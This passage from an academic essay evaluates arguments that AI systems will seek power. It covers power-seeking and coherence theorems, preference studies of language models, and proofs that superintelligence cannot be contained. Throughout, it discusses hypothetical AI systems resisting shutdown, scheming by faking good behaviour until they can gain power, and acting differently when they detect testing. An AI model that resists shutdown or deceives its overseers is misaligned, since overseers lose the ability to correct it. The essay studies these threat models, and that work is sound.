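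In the earlier example with three end states, shutdown is best a third of the time if the rewards for shutdown, A and B are independent draws from the same distribution. If we replace shutdown with eight dream states, in any of which the agent could stay forever, the best of the ten end states is in Dreamland 80 per cent of the time. The outside world hasn't changed, and an agent in Dreamland is no more useful or dangerous to anyone than one that is switched off.

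Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If they agree that agents would enter Dreamland, developers have an easy fix. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see the dream states as much the same, they give up counting states, the method that produced the result about shutdown.

The fix is harder than it looks. An agent that likes Dreamland best will go there at once and do no work, so nobody would want to deploy it. Developers could block access to Dreamland until they want the agent to stop, but then it has a reason to misbehave until they let it in. Carlsmith also points out that if a safety method makes systems less useful, cautious developers who adopt it will be at a disadvantage against careless ones.

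A defender can also accept the other half of the dilemma. For a system that wants to fetch coffee, a thousand ways of counting sheep are equally useless, so Dreamland is effectively one state, and the system avoids it for the same reason that it avoids shutdown. But this reply counts only the differences that are relevant to a goal, not every state in the diagram, so it relies on a premise about which goals AI systems will have. Most of those goals will plausibly concern the outside world, since developers train systems to do things there, but that is knowledge about developers and doesn't come from the theorem. Dreamland therefore seriously weakens the counting argument, but barely affects the informal argument that a system can't fetch coffee after someone switches it off.

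### Shuffled values and actual behaviour

The last challenge is about whether shuffling an agent's values can show how it will act. Thorstad describes an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it will shut itself down. Most ways of swapping those values among the states would make it do something else, but the agent acts on the values it has.

He compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of swaps that favour a crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit one. He doesn't think he got decent values just by luck, and he thinks a superintelligent system could learn them too, even from imperfect training.

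In the 2024 paper, Thorstad considers two ways to interpret the count. It is irrelevant from the agent's point of view, because the agent has already accounted for any uncertainty about rewards. From outside, the count might mean that slightly different designers or training could easily have produced the shuffled values. That would be worrying, but this interpretation needs an argument that developers have so little influence.

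On a third interpretation, probably the one most defenders have in mind, the count represents the *observer's* ignorance. Levinstein and Rushing say that goal agnostic power depends on what the observer knows, and Tarsney uses random goals for the same purpose. If we knew nothing about an agent's values, the share of possible values that favour resisting shutdown might be a reasonable guide to whether it would resist. That share becomes a worse guide as we learn more about the agent, and in Thorstad's own case we know a great deal, since he had parents, grew up among other people and has a long record of not robbing anyone.

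The argument therefore depends on how much anyone knows about the values of an advanced AI system. Thorstad thinks language models already show good moral understanding. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

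This answer is weak evidence about power-seeking, because a system that only wanted people to trust it would say the same thing. Thorstad himself says that a system that wished to disempower humanity would hardly announce its plans. Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee better values either. Carlsmith gives the example of a system programmed to lose at chess, which wouldn't start to see the point of winning as it became more intelligent. But to make his point about the theorem, Thorstad only needs to show that shuffling values is a poor substitute for finding out what they are, and he does. He doesn't need to prove that AI systems will have good values.

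Turner has also come to distrust some arguments of this type. His essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* criticises counting arguments for "scheming", in which a system fakes good behaviour so that it can gain power later. One commenter on the essay asks why rejecting the count should make scheming *improbable*. Someone who stops trusting a count has lost a reason to expect scheming, but needs separate evidence to expect that it won't happen.

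### Does the argument need so much?

Thorstad asks whether the theorem supports Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and a defender can object that the argument from power-seeking requires only a weaker claim. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about what a *wide range* of agents would be *likely* to do, whereas Carlsmith's fourth premise is about *some* deployed systems, and a single system could be very dangerous without being typical. Under Carlsmith's fifth premise, power-seeking will also scale "in aggregate", so no single system has to aim for control over everyone.

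Carlsmith doesn't consider all of his premises likely, either. In 2021 he gave Alignment Difficulty a probability of only 40 per cent, and the six premises together came to

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

By May 2022 his overall estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. An argument that the risk is 5 or 10 per cent can use much weaker premises than an argument that catastrophe is coming.

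Tarsney's version of the argument requires even less. Its premises are that agents have a default tendency to seek power and that, before deploying a new system, developers shouldn't be *extremely* confident that training has removed this tendency. He adds that a superhuman agent that valued power would pose a catastrophic risk. The argument doesn't require that most trained systems seek power. Tarsney defends only the claim about the default tendency, and says it is unclear whether such tendencies will be hard to remove.

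This objection succeeds on quantifier and modality, but only partly on degree. Thorstad is right that ordinary ambition doesn't disempower humanity, so the argument must eventually explain where the extreme degree comes from, even if many systems contribute to it. "Some" is also too weak for Alignment Difficulty, the premise that it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in use than to build attractive ones that do. To support that premise, a writer needs some idea of how common power-seeking would be among the systems that developers might build. Carlsmith's premises therefore need support of different strengths, so a reader should compare the theorem with each premise it supports separately.

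### One system in a hundred

How little does "some" need? Suppose that developers deploy 100 systems, and each has a 1 per cent chance of seeking power in a dangerous way. If the systems are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

With 500 systems, the chance is over 99 per cent. Keeping it below 1 per cent with 100 systems would require each system's own chance to be about 1 in 10,000 or less, which is one way to understand Tarsney's phrase "extremely confident".

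The calculation depends heavily on the systems being independent. If the 100 systems are copies that behave alike, either all seek power or none do, and the chance that at least one does is still 1 per cent. In an intermediate case, there might be a 10 per cent chance that the design has a flaw, which would give each copy a separate 10 per cent chance of seeking power. Each system's overall chance would still be 1 per cent.

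| Where the 1 per cent comes from | At least one of 100 seeks power | All 100 seek power |
|---|---|---|
| Each system has its own 1 per cent chance | 63 per cent | Practically never |
| The copies behave alike, and there is a 1 per cent chance that they all seek power | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| There is a 10 per cent chance of a flaw, which gives each copy a separate 10 per cent chance | 10 per cent | Practically never |

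In every row, an average of one system in 100 seeks power. Real deployments probably fall between the extremes, since companies run many copies of the same few models. In the office-task benchmark described earlier, two of the ten models took most of the shortcuts, so behaviour depends a lot on the model. But even the worst models usually followed the procedure, so copies of one model don't always do the same thing.

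Multiplying a low rate by a large number of copies, as if they were independent, can greatly overstate the chance that any of them will seek power. But copies that seek power together are harder to contain. If one grid system in 100 tries to seize control, engineers may be able to rely on the other 99, but not if all 100 try at once. Independence therefore makes Carlsmith's fourth premise easier to support and his fifth harder.

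The fifth premise needs its own support in any case. Carlsmith compares $1 trillion of damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and calls the difference between that and disempowering humanity "very big". He gives the fifth premise a 40 per cent probability even if the first four are true.

The word "probably" can also hide how much risk remains. A commenter on Turner's essay agrees that ordinary language-model training probably won't produce a schemer, but puts the chance that it will at about 5 per cent, not 0.1 per cent, and doesn't find that very reassuring.

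### From a tendency to near-certainty

The opposite mistake is to infer near-certainty from a claim about tendencies. Levinstein and Rushing set out what they call the "Ur-argument" for existential risk from AI. Two of its premises are that there are "natural pressures" for AI systems to pursue power at humans' expense and that "by default" nobody will have put the necessary safeguards in place, but it concludes that humanity *will* suffer an existential catastrophe. Levinstein and Rushing don't draw that conclusion themselves, and put the chance that an advanced system will pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25 per cent.

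Some of the certainty disappears whenever an argument has several steps. If it has six, and each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before, all six are true only 26 per cent of the time. For the whole chain to be 95 per cent likely, each step would have to be about 99 per cent likely. (The conclusion might still be true if a premise is false, so Carlsmith treats his own total as a lower bound. He also warns that splitting an argument into many premises can push the estimate down artificially.)

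A tendency to resist shutdown can make it almost certain that at least one system in a group will resist, without making it almost certain that any particular system will. If ten independent systems each have a 50 per cent chance of resisting, the probability that at least one resists is 99.9 per cent, but the probability that all ten do is only about one in a thousand. Someone who goes from "most goals favour resisting" to "this system will almost certainly resist" has moved from goals to a particular system and from "most" to "almost certainly", and the count of goals supports neither change.

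### When only full strength will do

A conclusion that no design can work does need an impossibility theorem or something equally general. One example is the claim that no possible method could check every AI system for safety. A hundred failed methods would be evidence that the problem is hard, but they wouldn't rule out methods that nobody has thought of yet. A single working method would refute the claim, whereas a claim about a tendency can survive many exceptions.

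Safety guarantees have a similar structure. Carlsmith calls a system *fully* PS-aligned (PS stands for "power-seeking") if no physically possible input would lead it to seek power in unintended ways because of problems with its objectives. It is *practically* PS-aligned if it doesn't do so on the inputs it will actually receive. Testing can provide evidence for the practical version, but no finite number of tests covers every possible input.

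Even the practical version is demanding if "never" is taken literally. Suppose a developer tests a system on 10,000 typical inputs and sees no power-seeking. If the true rate were 3 in 10,000, the developer would still get this result about 5 per cent of the time, because (1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05. Such a system would seek power about 300 times in a million uses. The tests therefore support only the claim that the system rarely seeks power, and only if the inputs in real use resemble those in the tests. A system that could tell when it was being tested might behave differently in real use.

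A proof could cover every input, so someone who promises a guarantee can't replace the theorem with a good track record. But the proof would be about a mathematical description of the system. If that description leaves out something that matters, such as a way for the system to change its own code, the guarantee may not hold for the system itself. A developer who claims only that a system is safe enough to use may not need a guarantee. Carlsmith regards a system that would seek power on some possible inputs as a warning sign, but says that practical alignment is what we ultimately care about.

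### Asking for too little or too much

A defender can make any argument pass this check by weakening its conclusion. "AI will disempower humanity" becomes "some AI systems will seek power", and then "some AI system may seek some kind of power". A chess program already seeks a kind of power when it takes control of the centre of the board, which Levinstein and Rushing use as an example of making a plan more robust. The last claim is therefore true without a theorem, but it gives nobody a reason to worry. A reader can catch this by putting the weakened claim back into the argument and checking whether the next premise still follows or remains as likely. For example, a chess program's control of the centre does not support Carlsmith's fifth premise.

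Critics more often expect the theorem to prove too much. Turner and colleagues say themselves that they haven't proved that superintelligent AI will seek power, so pointing this out is no objection to them. How strong the argument must be also depends on what the conclusion is used to justify. Thorstad writes that the unprecedented international concern about AI needs "a correspondingly strong argument". That seems right if governments are acting as though catastrophe were likely. But a government might reasonably pay for safety research because of a 5 per cent risk, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

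Readers can make the same mistake about Thorstad's conclusion. He concludes that the leading arguments don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is a much weaker claim than saying that AI systems won't seek power.

The remedy is to copy out the conclusion in the author's own words before looking at the theorem, keeping the quantifier, modality, degree and subject intact, and to write down and check both readings if the wording is ambiguous. Even a careful paraphrase won't do. Thorstad, for example, tells his readers that he has made Carlsmith's conditional premises unconditional, so that Disempowerment becomes the claim that the problem *will* scale to the full disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith gives this premise a probability of 40 per cent on the assumption that the first four are true. Multiplying by his figures for those four gives a probability of about 5 per cent that all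 five are true. Someone working from the paraphrase alone could easily attack Carlsmith for a prediction he never made.

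## Applying the checks to coherence theorems

Most power-seeking theorems describe agents that choose well by some fixed standard. The agents in Turner and colleagues' paper follow optimal policies, for example, and Tarsney's maximise expected utility. Writers who expect advanced AI systems to resemble such agents often argue from coherence. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), sets out their argument like this:

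1. There are coherence theorems, which state that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless one can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So one will be able to represent them as maximising expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if some other available strategy is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. For example, paying a dollar for something you could have had free is a dominated strategy. Writers usually go on to say that expected utility maximisers are dangerous because they will want power and resources and will resist being shut down.

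### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem that writers cite most often is about preferences over lotteries, like the ones Tarsney's agent chooses between. One can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness.** For any lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X, or both.
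- **Transitivity.** If it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then it finds X at least as good as Z.
- **Independence.** If it strictly prefers X to Y, then it also prefers a chance *p* of X, and otherwise Z, to the same chance of Y, and otherwise Z. This holds for every *p* between 0 and 1.
- **Continuity.** If it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

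Suppose an agent prefers coffee to tea and tea to water. It can choose either tea for certain or a gamble that gives it coffee with probability *p* and water otherwise. It will take the gamble when *p* is close to 1 and the tea when *p* is close to 0. If all four axioms hold, it is indifferent at exactly one value of *p*, say 0.7. We can then give coffee a utility of 1, tea 0.7 and water 0, and we can use them to predict its other choices. An even chance of coffee or water has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent would rather have tea.

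Without completeness, there may be no single switching point. The agent might take the gamble when *p* is above 0.8, take the tea when *p* is below 0.6, and have no settled preference in between. In that case, no single number would describe how much the agent values tea.

The theorem identifies the preferences that a utility function can represent. It doesn't involve trades or losses, and has no implications for what happens to agents with other preferences. So the claim in *AI prediction case study 5* that such agents can be exploited needs a separate argument. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, who tried to derive the theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities and left out completeness.

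He finds the same problem with every other result that writers have called a coherence theorem:

| Result | What it proves | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Savage's theorem | A similar result that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | Dominated strategies |
| Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Another result of the same kind | Dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Bets can guarantee an agent a loss if and only if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability, or it updates them in a non-standard way | Preferences |
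| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Preferences and dominated strategies |
| Complete class theorem | A policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that give every circumstance a chance | Agents whose preferences are not already complete and transitive |

The complete class theorem comes closest to the first premise. But it assumes two of the four axioms, so it can't be used to show that advanced agents will satisfy them.

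### An agent with a gap in its preferences

An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever one gets an extra dollar. An agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might still have none after someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this second kind of missing preference a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out. An agent with a preferential gap may choose at random if it has to choose, but that doesn't show it is indifferent.

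Would a gap cost the agent anything? Call the egg A, the egg minus a dollar A−, and the album B. The agent prefers A to A− but has a gap between B and each of them. It knows in advance that it will face two choices:

1. Take A, or go on to the next choice.
2. Take A−, or take B.

Since the agent doesn't prefer A to B, it might pass up A and go on. Since it doesn't prefer B to A−, it might then take A−, even though it could have had A. This is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own preferences.

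But the agent can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has turned down. Once it has turned down A, it can't take A−, so it takes B, which it doesn't consider worse than A. Thornley argues that this rule protects the agent against every money pump for completeness and never makes it act against its preferences. He assumes that its strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can work backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose the rule made the agent act against a preference by forbidding X and leaving only C, which is worse than X. The rule forbids X only if X is worse than something the agent turned down, say A. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Every option at the later choice was therefore worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would have taken A.

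The wording of the rule matters. John Wentworth earlier suggested that such an agent should trade only for something it strictly prefers. Under that rule, an agent that could swap A for B and then B for an improved A+ would refuse the first swap and never reach A+. A commenter found a problem with Thornley's rule too. Suppose an agent turns down X for a promising lottery, gets a poor result, and is then offered something slightly worse than X but better than what it has. It should accept, but the rule forbids it. Thornley agreed and limited the rule to cases where the agent has not learned the result of any gamble in the meantime.

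Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives a version in which the agent's preferences force it into the loss. Gustafsson assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on what it has passed up. Thornley replies that a prediction about AI needs a different assumption, about what advanced systems will actually do, and that a system following Thornley's rule would violate that assumption. He adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so an agent with incomplete preferences avoids those too.

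The assumption that the agent knows which trades are coming is more of a problem. Thornley says in the comments that he has become less convinced that it describes advanced AI, and that without it there may be some reason to expect transitive preferences. He doesn't make the same concession about completeness. An agent with complete preferences can also pass up A because it expects A+, find only A− and something worse, and end up with A−. In that case, the agent's mistaken beliefs caused the loss, not its preferences.

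### A quarrel over words?

Several commenters objected to the post's title because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is obviously a theorem related to coherence. One compared the title to saying that there are no voting impossibility theorems because Arrow's theorem has assumptions. Thornley answers that people can use the term "coherence theorems" however they like, but that no theorem fits the description in the argument's first premise, and the many theorems that are relevant to coherence don't support the argument's conclusion. This answer seems right, and it is the one that matters for checking a citation.

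The same commenter said that hardly anyone Thornley quotes believes that every advanced AI must maximise expected utility. It is easy to imagine a system that maximises expected utility except in one trivial situation that never comes up. Thornley replied that he is denying the weaker claim that every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. His counterexample is the agent with the egg and the album.

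Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing theorem in the comments. He proposed charging an agent with circular preferences a penny per trade. If an agent can't compare two options, he would swap them in whichever direction completes a money pump. Together with the complete class theorem, he wrote, this gives at least one coherence theorem. But circular preferences are only one way of violating transitivity, and Thornley's rule blocks the swaps. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that steers the future, isn't dominated, and doesn't fit the theory, and said that a rock with no preferences wouldn't count. Thornley answered that a rock is indifferent between everything, so its preferences are complete, and that his three-option agent could be as powerful as anyone likes.

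One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something must be so, but it doesn't show that a capable and useful system would have gaps in its preferences. The commenters disagreed about whether it would. One argued that an advanced system would think harder about whether the egg or the album was worth more, since thinking takes few resources. Another replied that working out complete preferences over everything might take too many, and that a system that learned its values from people might also learn their gaps.

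Other defenders don't rely on any single theorem. In an essay that Thornley quotes, Yudkowsky describes many results as spotlights shining on the same mathematical structure, and writes that no rival to expected utility has nearly as many. Game theory and much of control theory are also built on expected utility. This support is a good reason to use expected utility as a model of goal pursuit, but a weaker reason to expect every advanced agent to fit the model, because many of the results assume complete preferences. These include the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey, as well as the complete class theorem, so none of them applies to an agent whose preferences are incomplete.

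### Would an advanced system avoid exploitation?

*Will AI avoid exploitation?* (Bales 2025) accepts, unlike Thornley, that there are money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but finds none for continuity. Consider an agent that refuses to accept even the smallest risk of a particular disaster. It will pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-million chance of the disaster, and also to remove a one-in-a-billion chance. This may be foolish, but it doesn't guarantee the agent a loss.

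Bales also doubts the second premise, that advanced systems will avoid exploitable preferences. To run a money pump, someone has to know the system's preferences, have the goods to trade and want to exploit it. Such a person could probably exploit the system more easily by lying to it or by knowing more than it does about the stock market. Perfect consistency can also require an impossible amount of computation, and developers could put the same effort into making the system better at something else.

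His example of a company board shows that success doesn't require consistency. Suppose that two of three directors prefer plan X to plan Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Each director's own preferences can be transitive, but the board's majority preferences form a cycle. Companies run this way survive in competitive markets, presumably because nobody exploits the cycle or because voting has other advantages.

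Bales concludes that developing a system to be highly capable will probably push it towards avoiding exploitation, especially in situations it often faces. This is a claim about a tendency rather than a claim that the system will be a maximiser, and it leaves open how strong the tendency is.

### The agent that twitches

Even if the argument worked up to this point, it would need more support to get from maximising expected utility to being dangerous. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates his objection with a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature maximises expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to making exactly the twitches it makes in every situation it could be in, and 0 to everything else. If coherence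 is compatible with any behaviour, it can't by itself imply dangerous behaviour.

The argument therefore needs a premise about what an agent cares about. Thornley gives the example of an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent has wasted its money if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about making that sequence of swaps. None of the theorems can establish which of these it cares about.

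Grace accepts that coherence doesn't logically rule out any behaviour, but thinks it can still make some behaviour more likely. Her argument is about the preferences an agent actually has, not the ones an observer could invent for it. She describes an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. If the assistant actually wants to get a good membership and save money, it has a reason to change how it chooses, even though an observer could suppose that it wanted exactly this sequence.

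She expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed. An agent that sometimes works for a result and sometimes against it has less effect than one that consistently does either, just as two drivers who take turns at the wheel won't get far if they want to go to different cities. Few agents would resolve a conflict in their preferences by coming to want a complicated series of twitches.

This is a plausible answer to Shah, though Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the force is. She notes that humans still make choices that violate the axioms after hundreds of thousands of years. Her *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) lists what has to be true before an agent changes itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, face a large enough chance of loss, want to avoid the loss by becoming coherent, and be able to alter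 its own preferences.

One of Grace's examples conflicts with Thornley's argument. She imagines an agent that doesn't mind whether it buys a red ball when the price is between ten and fifteen blue balls, and expects it to end up valuing a red ball at exactly twelve. Not minding across a range of prices is a preferential gap. If Thornley is right, an agent that remembers what it has turned down could keep the gap and lose nothing. Grace's force would then act on circular preferences and other sources of waste, but not necessarily on gaps.

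### Deleting the theorems

To rebuild the argument without the theorems, we have to strike out the first premise and any claim that an agent with other preferences is bound to lose something. Circular preferences can stay, because anyone can see that paying a penny for each lap of a circle is a waste. So can most of Grace's argument. The strongest version that remains goes something like this:

1. Developers train AI systems to complete long and difficult tasks, and keep the ones that succeed.
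2. A system that undoes its own work, or keeps changing what it is trying to achieve, will succeed less often.
3. Training therefore favours systems that push steadily towards an outcome, at least on the kinds of task they train on.
4. More capable systems will probably do this on longer tasks and in less familiar situations.
5. So advanced AI systems will tend to pursue goals competently.

The rebuilt argument no longer contains "must", "all" or "expected utility". It also doesn't establish whether a system has *one* set of goals in every situation. A system could pursue one goal effectively in the morning and a conflicting one in the afternoon if nobody tested it on both together.

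The fourth step is the least certain because it goes beyond what training directly rewards. But experiments can test it, and no theorem in the table above would make it more likely. The main risk in rebuilding the argument is using "coherent" to mean "not obviously wasteful" in one line and "has a utility function" in the next. That change in meaning reintroduces the missing theorem's conclusion without proving it.

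### Measuring preferences in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether AI systems have consistent preferences. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. In the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent. Utility functions also fitted the choices of larger models better. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

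This supports transitivity, but the study couldn't detect preferential gaps, because the models had to answer "A" or "B" even if they had such a gap. Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how decisively and consistently the models answered. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the same criticism of the human preference data used in training, which generally doesn't let people say that two options are incomparable. A better test would find pairs of options where a model has no clear preference, improve one option slightly, and see whether the model then reliably chooses the improved option.

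Later studies give a more mixed picture:

- Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models were at or near perfect on transitivity and continuity. But moving an option to another place on the menu could change how much a model valued it, and so could adding a third option that was clearly worse. "Completeness" in this study only means that the model picked something on the menu.
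- Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models with up to 35 billion parameters on moral dilemmas, jokes and factual comparisons. One model would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but would strongly prefer to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Random noise around a single ranking could not explain such patterns. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better.
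- Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that no single utility function could reproduce six models' numerical judgments about flights, apartments and hotels. But these were estimates of what a person would want, so they are weaker evidence about the models' own preferences.

The mixture of rankings resembles a conjecture by a commenter on Thornley's post, that an agent with gaps behaves as if it rolled a die to pick a utility function before a game and then stuck to it. Thornley thought this roughly matched an existing theorem. The agent is safe because it sticks to one utility function. Suppose that one ranking puts B above A and A−, and another puts both of them above B. An agent that uses the first ranking to pass up A, and then switches to the second, will take A− and suffer the loss that Thornley's rule prevents. The models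 that Chawla and colleagues studied might therefore be exploitable in a way that Thornley's agent isn't, though they weren't offered a series of trades.

Consistent answers may also have little to do with what a system tries to achieve. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utility functions to seven models' choices, and these functions correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. When the models were simply urged to do well, their work won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so they were able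 to improve, but their stated preferences didn't motivate them to.

### Does behaviour become more coherent?

The rebuilt argument is about behaviour, not answers to a questionnaire, so the most relevant evidence is how systems act on long tasks. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes by several models from 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. They ran each task many times and split the error into bias, which is a consistent tendency towards the same wrong result, and variance, which is inconsistency between runs:

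error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models made fewer mistakes overall. Their mistakes were more consistent than smaller models' on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones. They expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it steadily pursues a wrong goal.

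This is evidence against one worry, but not against the claim that advanced systems will tend to pursue goals competently. If a model fails each task one time in a hundred, in a different way each time, nearly all of its error is variance. Its error-incoherence is then close to 1, even though it achieves its aim 99 per cent of the time. The measure can also be computed only when the correct answer is known. A system competently pursuing a goal that its developers hadn't thought of might still do well on every task in the study.

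The case for competent goal pursuit therefore rests mainly on what AI systems can already do. As of late 2026, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is hard to do without keeping to a goal for many steps. But these goals come mostly from the user's instructions, and finishing an assigned task is different from having lasting goals of one's own.

### "Must be a maximiser" and "tends to pursue goals"

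Neither the original conclusion nor the rebuilt one implies the other, so the rebuilt one isn't just a weaker form of the original. The twitching creature maximises expected utility without achieving anything that anyone would call a goal. Thornley's agent has no utility function, but it can still be excellent at getting eggs and albums. Someone who worries about AI systems that work steadily towards bad outcomes needs the claim about competence, and a proof that those systems have utility functions wouldn't establish it.

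Someone who wanted to apply a theorem about expected utility maximisers, such as Tarsney's, could still use the original conclusion. Coherence theorems would then support the bridge premise of a power-seeking theorem, and a gap in the coherence argument would carry over to the power-seeking argument. Turner and Tadepalli's result about retargetable agents avoids this problem because it doesn't require an agent to maximise anything.

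| Conclusion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced agents must be expected utility maximisers. | Needed, but no cited theorem supports it | Only a proof could rule out every alternative, and an agent with gaps can avoid dominated strategies. |
| Agents with complete and transitive preferences must maximise expected utility or follow a dominated policy. | Needed, and the complete class theorem supports it | Someone still has to show that AI systems have such preferences. |
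| Advanced systems will be under some pressure to stop defeating their own aims. | Replaceable | Waste is costly, as anyone can see without a theorem. |
| Advanced systems will tend to pursue goals competently. | Replaceable | Developers train for it, and current systems already do it on assigned tasks. |
| Advanced systems will be dangerous because they are good at pursuing bad goals. | Idle | This depends on what the systems want and can do, and coherence theorems cover neither. |

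Carlsmith's argument is an example of the last row. He tries to avoid models of utility maximisation, so he can accept everything in Thornley's post without changing a premise.

Thornley would agree with the first two verdicts, but he doesn't deny that advanced systems might be close to expected utility maximisers for other reasons. When a commenter suggested that anyone trying to build the most powerful agent possible would probably build something very close to one, he said this could well be right. Yudkowsky would reject the first verdict. He argues that an agent is dominated whenever it passes up free money, not only when someone pumps money out of it, and he doesn't think Thornley has described a powerful agent that avoids both. Thornley's other critics would say that almost nobody makes the claim in the first row, and that they meant the claims in the third and fourth. If so, they lose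 little by giving up the theorems, but they must also stop suggesting that mathematics has settled the matter.

The sharpest disagreement is about a case the table leaves out: a powerful agent built *not* to maximise expected utility. Thornley says his main target is the idea that such an agent would probably turn into a maximiser later. This matters to him because he hopes to use preferential gaps to build agents that let people shut them down. The pressure towards coherence that Grace describes might close the gaps if they cause waste, but there is no obvious reason why it would if they don't. Researchers could test this by training a system to have such gaps, training it further on long and difficult tasks, and checking whether the gaps are still there.

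## Applying the checks to impossibility theorems

Writers cite coherence theorems to support claims about what advanced AI systems will be like, and impossibility theorems to support claims about what nobody can ever find out or guarantee about them. Many of the impossibility arguments go back to a result that Alan Turing proved in 1936.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs halt and others run forever. A program that counts up from 1 until it passes 100 will halt, but one that counts up from 1 until it reaches a negative number won't. The halting problem is to find one procedure that correctly determines, for every program and input, whether the program will halt on that input. Turing proved that no such procedure exists.

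Suppose a procedure could correctly determine whether any program halts on a given input. Someone could then use it to write a program called Contrary, which takes the code of any program as input and uses the procedure to check whether that program would halt when run on its own code. If the result is yes, Contrary loops forever. If the result is no, it halts. When Contrary is run on its own code, it does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the procedure is wrong in either case.

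A question is undecidable if no procedure answers every instance of it correctly in finite time. In 1953 Henry Rice showed that almost every question about what programs do is undecidable. His theorem covers any property that depends only on what output a program gives for each input, as long as some programs have the property and others don't.

The proof turns a procedure for recognising the property into a solution to the halting problem. It starts with a program Q that has the property and assumes that a program that never outputs anything lacks it. (If the silent program has the property, the proof uses a Q that lacks it.) To find out whether a program P halts on some input, we write a new program that first runs P on that input and then behaves exactly like Q. The new program has the property if P halts, but lacks it if P runs for ever, because it then never outputs anything. A procedure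 that always recognised the property would therefore tell us whether P halts.

### A program that harms people if another one halts

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the same construction to harm. It describes a program that runs any given program T and then calls a routine that harms people. T is cut off from the outside world, so the combined program does harm if and only if T halts. The theorem is correct, because a procedure that could decide whether any given program will harm people would solve the halting problem.

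The bridge premise is the article's "Assumption 2". It requires that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than any human, be able to simulate any program and have at least one way to harm people. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that "total containment" is impossible. Containment here means a strategy that blocks the machine's actions when they would harm people and allows them otherwise.

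An early draft of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) stated this conclusion about containment without the word "total". The published version adds that word, and also notes that the halting problem doesn't make every program unpredictable and that approximate methods might achieve an arbitrarily small error rate. The title didn't change, so a writer who relies on it makes a stronger claim than the published version supports.

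### Every program and one program

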